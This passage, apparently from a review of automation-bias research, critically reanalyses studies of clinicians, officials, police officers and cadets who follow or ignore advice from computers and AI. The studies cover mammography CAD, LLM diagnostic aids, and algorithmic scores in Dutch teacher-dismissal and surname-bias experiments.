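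Tsai and colleagues (2003) included a proper baseline by having thirty trainee physicians read ten electrocardiograms, tracings of the heart's electrical activity, sometimes with the computer's printed interpretation and sometimes without. The interpretation raised the share of findings they got right from 48.9% to 55.4%. Where the computer was wrong, trainees made the same error in 67.7% of readings when they could see its interpretation and in 34.6% when they could not. So about half of the apparent deference to the computer came from ordinary difficulty in reading the tracings.

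### Missing marks on mammograms

The most detailed work concerns mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be cancer. The person reading the mammogram is supposed to examine it first, then use the marks to catch anything overlooked, and then decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

In an earlier British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, which on average made no significant difference. Few of those cases were cancers that the tool had missed, so Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled 60 cases that included many more of them for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Twenty readers judged these cases with the tool's marks, and did so badly that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge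 the same cases without the marks.

| Share of decisions that were right | With the marks | Without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers the tool marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers where it marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers it left unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with false marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases without marks | 94% | 88% |

Experienced readers who knew the locations of the cancers judged that six were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it.

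The researchers could not randomise readers between the two groups because they conceived the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones. The unaided readers also recalled more women in every category, including those with no cancer and those whose cancer the tool had marked correctly. The gap for correctly marked cancers was nine points, which was not statistically significant. A correct mark shouldn't make a cancer harder to spot, so this gap may mean that the unaided readers were simply more willing to recall women. If so, the missing marks account for about 16 of the 25 points.

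Readers had good reason to be reassured when the tool marked nothing. It placed about two marks on the average case, so they learned little from a mark, whereas an unmarked case was unusual. All the aided readers had taken part in the earlier trial, where each 60-case set had between 7 and 13 unmarked cases, only one or two of them cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had warned the readers of the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the tool had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

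Alberdi and colleagues suggest that this reassurance could do harm in two ways. A reader might search an unmarked film less thoroughly and never see the cancer. Or the reader might see something ambiguous, notice that the software had not marked it, and decide that it was harmless. In the second case, the reader is using the software to decide what is cancer, though its makers built it only to point out places to look.

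### False marks, and effects that cancel out

The earlier trial was better designed to measure the influence of marks, since the same people read each case with and without them, in random order. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the trial's paper reports to see which features each reader had marked on the films. They focused on 45 women with cancer whom at least one reader had failed to recall.

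With the tool, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to call a cancer feature suspicious if it was correctly marked, and 3.7 points less likely if it was not. False marks made readers 4.9 points more likely to judge a harmless feature suspicious. Across all the cancer features, the gains and losses cancelled out on average, which is why the original trial had seemed to show that readers ignored the software.

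The loss of 3.7 points is much smaller than the 25-point loss in the 2004 study. The dissimilar groups and deliberately difficult cases in that study probably both contribute to the difference.

The reanalysis also found that in about 13.5% of the recalls of women with cancer, the reader had pointed to the wrong part of the film. Such trials usually score only whether a woman was recalled, so they wrongly count these cases as successes.

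In *Automation bias in action*, a recent eye-tracking experiment with a commercial AI product, Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme to judge 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader recalls) for the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

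For the 14 normal cases with false prompts, however, readers raised fewer false alarms with the AI. Median specificity, the share of healthy women a reader correctly does not recall, rose from 21% to 39%. False marks had the opposite effect in 2008. One possible reason for the difference is that each prompt in the newer system carried a suspicion score out of 100, and a low score may reassure a worried reader that the feature is probably harmless. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked this case for recall without the AI, but only two did with it.

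Everyone read without AI first, so the order of the sessions could also explain the results. In the second session, the readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which would also have happened if they had become less inclined to recall women over time. A group reading twice without AI would have shown whether this happened.

The eye-tracking results don't establish how readers missed the cancers. Readers looking at the cancers that the AI missed made 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47, and their average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. These changes of about 5% seem too small to explain such a large fall in detection, although in AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane attributes the fall to this narrower search. Readers are at least as likely to have looked at many of these cancers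 and judged them harmless.

Laboratory research with unaided comparison groups supports the general pattern. *The message matters* cites several experiments in which correct marks reduced misses, while missing or misplaced marks made people miss more than they would have without software. Both effects may occur because the software directs people's attention. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that AI improved detection while helping radiologists give more attention to suspicious areas, which could make them more likely to miss a cancer outside those areas.

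### What experience protects against

Some software suggests a conclusion instead of marking areas to examine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

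| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, experience made almost no difference. A radiologist with five months' practice would presumably do worse alone than one with eleven years', so good suggestions probably helped the beginners most. But Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes that nobody read the films without the AI, so the study cannot confirm this or show how many of the 12 films would have been difficult anyway.

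The inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Anyone who believed that would be sensible to follow the AI. This group was also significantly more likely than either of the others to follow the AI when it suggested too serious a category. Beginners may find it hard to dismiss a warning about cancer, particularly when wrongly accepting it seems safer than wrongly dismissing it.

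AI false alarms on brain scans also affected less experienced readers more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the walls of arteries, on 20 scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without its help and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from 30 readings, so a single susceptible reader could have changed it considerably.

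In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) divided the 50 readers in the British CAD trial by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases. The tool raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, but it reduced the sensitivity of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on the 15 most difficult cancers.

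These results are less contradictory than they look. Skilled readers find difficult cancers that less skilled readers miss with or without software. The software tends to leave the same cancers unmarked, so skilled readers have more correct answers to lose if they rely on it. But a specialist who knows what a harmless branching artery looks like can immediately reject a false alarm that marks one. Six readers are a very small group, though, and the researchers found the pattern by exploring the data of a finished trial.

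Experience may also help only within a person's own speciality. In Friedman's study, students gained more from the diagnostic programs than qualified physicians did, and in Goddard's, more experienced general practitioners changed fewer of their answers. Senior doctors may just change their minds less, and neither result shows that they are better at telling good advice from bad.

### Biased models and advice labelled as human

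Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing failure. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Without AI predictions, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points.

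One biased prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about as much as four standard ones raised it. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were X-rays with the areas that influenced the prediction highlighted. With explanations, the biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, which is not significantly better than without them, and the standard models raised it by 4.4. A biased model makes the same mistake for the same kind of patient, so a clinician who used one for months might learn to correct for it, or might absorb the bias. The participants had only nine patients each, which was too few for either to happen.

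The clinicians in that experiment knew that a computer had made the predictions. Gaube and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from emergency and internal medicine eight chest X-rays each, with written advice. Human experts had written all the advice, and the researchers varied only its label, telling some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They made the advice wrong in two of the eight cases.

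Wrong advice made both radiologists and other physicians less accurate, and labelling the advice as AI made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated advice with the AI label as poorer in quality, but they were no more accurate when wrong advice carried that label. Similarly, people's stated distrust of advice is a poor guide to whether they check it. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. The experiment had no unaided group, so some of those errors may have had nothing to do with the advice.

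This evidence suggests that doctors defer to advice no matter who appears to give it, so a study that compared computer advice only with human advice would have missed the problem.

In double reading of mammograms, a second reader reviews a first opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first opinion if it came from AI rather than a colleague. They also dismissed a few correct AI findings. Doctors may have been more sceptical of AI, but the AI and the human readers also made different mistakes, and the AI's false alarms may have been easier to recognise. Gaube's experiment avoids this problem because the advice was identical under both labels. In the breast screening study, final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person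 did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

### Physicians given wrong advice by language models

Language models can give reasons for a diagnosis, and a physician can ask them for more detail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Physicians who had completed training in AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. One group received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's recommendations.

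The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, records 50 participants, and the published results cover 44. Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 20.7). This difference is an average over six cases, and both groups had good advice in three of them. If scores on those three were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

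As in Dratsch's experiment, the gap reflects both the help from good advice and the harm from bad advice. The same laboratory's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much good advice can help. Among 60 physicians with similar training, those with access to a language model scored about 71% and those with only conventional resources about 43%. The two trials cannot simply be combined, but a large part of the 14-point gap may be help that the second group never received.

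*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes a smaller test on rare blood disorders. When the model's answer was misleading, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval ran from 6 to nearly 5,900, so the result establishes little beyond the direction of the effect.

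In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of who changed which answers. They built CORA, a language-model system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and its passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

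The published totals are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | When CORA was right | When CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| Wrong | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | None became right, 44 stayed wrong |

Physicians gave up a right answer in 23 decisions, or 3% of the total. But they had a right answer and received wrong advice in only 48 decisions, and they gave up the right answer in 17 of these (35%). In the other six of the 23, they gave up a right answer even though CORA agreed with it, so people clearly change right answers for reasons other than deference.

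The same arithmetic explains some reassuringly low figures in pathology. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong AI advice. If a model is rarely wrong, these percentages will be low even if pathologists accept all its advice. Judging how well they resisted wrong advice would require knowing how often the AI was wrong while the pathologist was right.

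In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the researchers checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, participants gave up a right answer 38 times and corrected a wrong one 29 times, whereas CORA's physicians corrected almost five answers for each right one they lost. Under time pressure, participants still gave up right answers 7% of the time, though their estimates were further from the truth.

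### When a citation seems to support the answer

CORA's physicians were easier to mislead when at least one cited passage seemed to support the wrong answer. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no passage seemed to support the wrong one. They also adopted good advice more often when the passages seemed to support it, in 77% of cases compared with 34% otherwise.

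Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage on the right disease can make a wrong answer look verified even though the passage proves nothing. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. Physicians who were already inclined to believe the answer may well have read an ambiguous passage as confirmation. To find out whether the belief or the perceived support comes first, an experimenter would have to attach good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers.

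These physicians had to commit to an answer first, as Goddard's general practitioners did, and then consider every passage before revising that answer. This may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

Chanda and colleagues describe the physicians' behaviour as selective reliance rather than automation bias, which they would expect to drive resistance to wrong advice towards zero. This is a stricter criterion for automation bias than Mosier and Skitka's. Under theirs, a physician who lets an aid replace the search for information on some questions shows automation bias, even if the physician rejects its answer on others.

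### Ignoring good advice

The largest loss in the CORA experiment came from under-reliance. Physicians kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA had the right one, over three times as often as they gave up a right answer for a wrong one. If they had accepted every answer CORA gave, their accuracy would have been 87.5% instead of 82.6%. Choosing correctly whenever they and CORA disagreed would have raised it to 94%.

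In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty American physicians worked through up to six cases in an hour. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

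The physicians may not have ignored good advice, because they wrote their own prompts, while the researchers wrote the prompts when the model worked alone. Some physicians may have asked narrow questions and never received the answer that would have helped. They would need training in how to use the model, while physicians who read a good answer and reject it have a different problem.

Later trials have been more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer. In the other, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone in either trial. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests that benefits may be larger when physicians have had AI training or when the software is part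 of a collaborative workflow.

The same doctors can follow bad advice and ignore good advice. The general practitioners in Goddard's study accepted good and bad advice about equally often, so they were too cautious when the software was right and too trusting when it was wrong. CORA's physicians could partly tell useful corrections from harmful ones, accepting 64% of the useful ones and 35% of the harmful ones. Researchers will mostly find excessive trust in trials with many planted errors and excessive caution in trials of a strong model.

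To compare the two patterns fairly, researchers would have to give the same doctors right advice, wrong advice and no advice, assigned at random across the same set of cases. Half the doctors would answer before seeing the advice, and half would see it immediately. Tsai's 2003 experiment with electrocardiograms and Jabbour's 2023 experiment had some of these features, but each presented the advice in only one way.

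This distinction affects what doctors should be told, because a general warning to distrust the software would probably make them reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. In the CORA experiment, physicians had 171 opportunities to correct a wrong answer and 48 to abandon a right one. A warning that reduced acceptance of both kinds of advice by ten percentage points would have preserved about five right answers but prevented about 17 corrections.

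## Survey experiments on public decision-makers

Gaube's experiment compared advice labelled as human with the same advice labelled as AI. Researchers in public administration use this comparison as their main test of automation bias. They also ask whether officials follow advice more readily when it fits a prejudice, a question that researchers in aviation and medicine have rarely studied. Most of their evidence comes from vignettes, short written cases that people judge in an online survey.

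### Dismissing a teacher

Officials dismissed Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record, because an algorithm gave her a low score. Writers on automated government often cite her case, but it doesn't show why the officials acted on the score. They may have trusted it more than her record, or their rules may have required them to act on it.

Each participant in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment played a board member of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. (Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers, so an ordinary citizen could face this decision.) For each teacher, participants saw a short evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her future performance. They did not have to follow the score. The researchers said it had proved 95% accurate, and told half of the participants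 that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it and the other half that consultants had.

The lowest score and the worst evaluation always belonged to different teachers. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had either a mixed evaluation or the best of the three, while the teacher with the worst evaluation scored 6 or 8. Participants followed the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4.

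| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among the citizens, the source of the score made no detectable difference. In the two citizen studies combined, 11.1% followed the score when it came from the algorithm and 10.5% when it came from the consultants. The true effect of the algorithm label could plausibly range from lowering adherence by about two percentage points to raising it by about four, so a strong preference for machine advice is unlikely in this task, but a weak one is possible. The civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (odds ratio 0.54).

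### What the result leaves open

The researchers could not measure how much either adviser influenced people because no group saw only the personnel evaluations. Still, the rates were low enough that the score could have led at most about 12 in 100 citizens to dismiss the teacher with the 4, even if none would have dismissed her without seeing it.

The true number is probably smaller, because some people may have answered carelessly. In the first study, 11.2% of participants who were given the algorithm's score dismissed the third teacher, whom neither source ranked last. That is nearly as many as followed the score. Some may have been looking for a compromise, but others may have clicked without reading.

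It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. Skitka's students knew which source to believe, but here only the score had a stated accuracy. Someone who took the 95% literally should have sided with the evaluation only if they thought the personnel officer was even more reliable. Roughly 80% of the citizens sided with the evaluation, so by that reasoning most of them under-relied on good advice.

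One could reasonably reply that it is hard to know what "95% accurate" means for a ten-point scale, and that a participant might think it unfair to end someone's job over a number nobody has explained. But the experiment can't settle the matter, because the decision it poses has no right answer. It measures how much weight people give to a score when other evidence contradicts it, without establishing how much they should.

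Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that their results differ from those in aviation and healthcare because pilots and doctors use reliable automation every day. Only 21% of the citizens who received algorithmic advice said they knew that public bodies used algorithms. The researchers expect that deference could grow as officials get used to software that performs well, as the attentional account would also predict.

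### Testing for selective adherence

Earlier research in public administration found that officials and politicians give more weight to information that fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to show the same selective adherence to algorithmic advice, following it more when it matched a stereotype.

They also expected algorithms to make it worse, partly by weakening people's sense of responsibility. A prejudiced official might welcome a score that looks neutral because it provides a respectable reason for a decision the official already favoured.

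To test these ideas, the researchers varied the surname of the teacher with the 4 in the second citizen study and the civil-servant study. Half of the participants saw a typical Dutch surname. The other half saw El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. The analysis included only participants of Dutch descent.

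| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| **Citizens, both together** | **8.6%** | **12.3%** |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| **Civil servants, both together** | **8.3%** | **5.0%** |

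The citizens dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% of the time when she had a Dutch one. The authors write that the Moroccan surname made her 50% more likely to lose her contract, but that figure is based on an odds ratio of 1.5. Odds are the number of people who dismissed her divided by the number who didn't. Her probability of being dismissed was 43% higher, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. The two figures are close only because dismissal was rare. If the rates had been 60% and 50%, the odds ratio would still have been 1.5, but she would have been only 20% more likely to lose her contract.

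The statistical evidence for this difference is weak. If the surname had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 8%. The authors had registered their prediction in advance, which is the usual justification for reporting the 4%. But when they ran the study on civil servants, the gap went the other way, so the outcome that a one-sided test ignores was a real possibility. When they excluded citizens who had not read the task properly, the gap shrank to 9.5% against 7.0% and was no longer significant. They plausibly attribute this to the smaller sample, but both rates also fell, which suggests that some of the apparent adherence was carelessness.

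The results for algorithmic advice alone are weaker still. With the algorithm's score, the surname made a difference of one percentage point, or about two people. Almost all of the overall gap came from participants who thought that consultants had produced the score. The two gaps did not differ significantly (p = .147), so the result doesn't show that algorithms protect people from this bias. It doesn't show that the gaps were equal either, and the authors rely on the combined figure when they conclude that people follow algorithms selectively. The data did not support their prediction that algorithms would make the bias worse.

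A more basic problem with the design is that the teacher with the Moroccan surname, El Amrani, always had the lowest score. Citizens who dismissed her may have done so because the score matched their stereotype, or because they were prejudiced against her and would have dismissed her whatever her score. The second explanation is ordinary discrimination, which doesn't involve advice. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed to show some participants El Amrani with a high score, or with no score. If the surname mattered only when her score was low, that would be good evidence of selective adherence.

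### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

The civil servants were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname (p = .02). The citizens had shown a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction. Across the two studies combined, participants dismissed the teacher with a Moroccan surname 7.8% of the time and the one with a Dutch surname 8.4% of the time.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the Dutch childcare benefits scandal explains the reversal. The government had resigned over it weeks before the survey went out. A third of the civil servants mentioned it when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, and many added criticism. In their view, officials had just seen what could happen when a government singles out people of foreign descent, and were determined not to do the same.

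The scandal could also explain why the civil servants distrusted the algorithm. They followed the consultants' score almost as often as the citizens in the previous study had (8.6% against 9.5%), but followed the algorithm's less than half as often (4.8% against 10.8%). Among the 498 civil servants who said they had not known that public organisations used algorithms, the gap between the two advisers was smaller and not significant (6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants). The published percentages imply a gap of roughly five points among those who did know. This fits the authors' explanation, but so few people followed the score that the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People who know about government algorithms may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as how closely they follow politics.

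The study can't confirm the explanation, because more than the scandal had changed since the citizens took part. The participants were now officials. They were older (55 on average, instead of 47), and more of them were men and more were graduates. They belonged to a survey panel linked to the government, which may have made them keener to appear unprejudiced, as the authors acknowledge. This survey also had no attention check, and the teacher with the 4 always had the best evaluation, which made dismissing her harder to justify.

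Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so no one knows whether their answers changed. They may always have been wary of algorithms, or of disadvantaging a minority. If citizens surveyed in February 2021 had also turned against the algorithm and favoured El Amrani, the scandal would be a more likely explanation for the change than differences between officials and the public. A later survey of civil servants could show whether any effect faded.

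### Judging defendants

Other researchers have studied selective adherence in criminal justice, where American courts use software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe 2019 experiments by Green and Chen in which members of the public read details of arrests and predicted each defendant's risk, with or without an algorithm's assessment. Participants gave more weight to the algorithm when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

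This design avoids the main weakness of the teacher experiment. Because some participants made their predictions without any advice, the researchers could distinguish a tendency to rate black defendants as riskier from a tendency to respond differently to advice about them. It is therefore better evidence of selective adherence, at least among lay people. (Stevenson found a similar pattern in the decisions of Kentucky judges.)

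Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, also in 2019, gave lay people a similar task and found that the algorithm's prediction did not significantly change their decisions. This was true even when the researchers rewarded them for correct predictions or gave them feedback showing that the algorithm was accurate. If the algorithm was better than the participants, they were under-relying on it.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that neither group of researchers compared the algorithm's advice with a human expert's, so any influence it had might have come from receiving professional advice of any kind.

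Their other objection, which matters more for measuring automation bias, is that the participants saw no second source that contradicted the algorithm, so following it didn't require them to disregard anything. The experiments can show that a score influences people differently depending on the defendant's race, but a person who moves towards the score may just be making sensible use of new information.

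### Police officers and advice that matches their experience

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, studied advice that matched people's professional judgment rather than a stereotype. They showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three crimes each and asked where they would wait to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations.

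The researchers had used interviews with other officers to work out which location most would expect to be right. In one case, robbers had attacked a cash machine and driven off in a fast car. Officers said that such robbers nearly always head for the motorway, so of the two locations, only the one near the motorway entrance matched their experience. The researchers randomly varied which location the AI recommended and whether it gave a reason.

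Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the recommendation matched professional judgment and about 4.9 when it did not. Giving a reason for the recommendation made no significant difference to trust. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it. The researchers conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and trust only advice that confirms what they already thought.

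That conclusion is too strong. Officers' average trust in advice that went against professional judgment was 4.9, above the middle of the scale, so they generally trusted this advice too, only somewhat less than advice that matched. The effect on behaviour also looks small. According to the published regression, an officer whose trust was 4.9 would follow the AI about 57% of the time, and one whose trust was 5.3 about 59%. Matching advice might affect decisions in ways other than through trust, but the article doesn't report how often officers followed each type of recommendation.

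A rough calculation from the regression implies that officers chose the AI's location in about 170 of their 294 decisions (58%). Only 132 of the recommendations matched professional judgment. Even if officers followed all of those, they must also have followed nearly a quarter of the 162 that didn't match.

This does not necessarily show automation bias, because the officers may have had their own reasons for choosing the unexpected location. The interviews established what officers usually think, but an individual participant might have disagreed. Some participants chose a location without any advice, and their choices would have shown how common such disagreement was. The researchers left this group out of the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

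### Prior judgment and prejudice

Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own judgment is not necessarily a bias. Suppose an officer picks the right location 70% of the time, the AI picks it 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, the chance that the AI is right is

**0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 90%**

When they disagree, either the AI is right and the officer wrong, or the reverse, and the chance that the AI is right is

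**0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63%**

A perfectly rational officer would therefore trust the AI more when it agreed with her. In this example, she should also follow it when it disagreed, because it would still probably be right. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, she should stick with her own choice. Selten and colleagues did not tell officers how accurate the AI was, and neither location was objectively right, so their experiment can't show whether the officers gave their own judgment too much weight.

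This defence doesn't apply to the surname in the teacher experiment. An officer's belief about motorways comes from experience of similar crimes and bears directly on where the robbers went. The teacher's score and evaluation were the same whatever her surname, and a Moroccan surname is no evidence that she teaches badly. Someone who gives her score more weight because of her surname is using the advice to discriminate.

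The two can be hard to tell apart, because prejudice can feel like professional experience. An officer who has spent years stopping young men from one neighbourhood will have caught more offenders there, partly because he looked there more often. An algorithm trained on his arrests will recommend the same neighbourhood. This will look to him like a second opinion, although it comes from the same skewed records. The calculation above assumes that the officer and the AI make unrelated mistakes. Here they make the same ones, so their agreement should reassure him much less than the 90% figure suggests.

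Selten and colleagues worry that officers who weigh advice against their own knowledge may catch an algorithm's mistakes but are unlikely to catch those that match their prejudices. Officers may also reject a fairer algorithm because its recommendations seem wrong to them. Requiring a human to make the final decision would then do least for the people officers are prejudiced against, who most need the protection.

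An experimenter could separate prejudice from prior judgment by asking participants for their own view before showing them the advice, then varying independently whether the advice agrees with that view and whether it fits a stereotype. If participants with the same initial judgment gave more weight to unfavourable advice about El Amrani than about Jansen, their prior judgment could not explain the difference.

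### Experience with AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked participants for an answer before giving them advice. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of military aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in training, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

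They expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They thought people who knew nothing would be suspicious of it, people who knew a great deal would understand its limits, and beginners would overestimate both the technology and their own understanding of it. The results fit this prediction. As participants' background in AI increased, the estimated chance that they would change their answer after AI advice rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16%.

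Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias, but they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. A higher rate could therefore mean that beginners accepted more bad advice, more good advice, or both. The right-hand end of the curve, which shows the highest levels of background, also depends on relatively few people. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

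Most participants also had good reason to take advice. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, and guessing would have given them 2.5. If someone can barely do better than chance and hears that an adviser has been extensively tested, changing their answer is sensible. The advice was no better than a coin toss, but the participants had no way of knowing that.

The study does contain a more direct measure of whether people used advice well. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. At 50%, they were effectively accepting right and wrong advice equally often. This supports the idea that experienced people are more discriminating, but it can't show that experience with AI made them so, because participants weren't assigned their background in AI and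 may have differed in other ways that helped them recognise aircraft.

### Cadets and soldiers

In 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations, and the comparison group did so after 23%.

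The advice was randomly right half the time, so it would have contradicted a participant's first answer in about half of the rounds, whether or not that answer was correct. If people rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, the cadets changed theirs in about 28% of disagreements and the public in about 46%.

This time the researchers also separated two errors: accepting wrong AI advice, which they counted as automation bias, and rejecting correct advice, which they counted as algorithm aversion. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer from the picture. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to both errors. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was thoroughly tested as when it was still in training, but whether the adviser was human made no significant difference.

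The authors suggest that the academy's training, which includes working with AI, may explain the cadets' performance, but they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77% right in practice compared with 52% for the public. People who know the answer need advice less and can more easily tell when it is wrong.

The groups differed in several other ways. The public sample took part in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to many people, and came from nine countries. The cadets were mostly men (72%, compared with 43% of the public sample). To test whether its AI training worked, an academy could randomly assign some cadets to take the course before the test and others to take it afterwards.

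Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military. The sample is also limited because cadets are students who have not yet commanded anyone.

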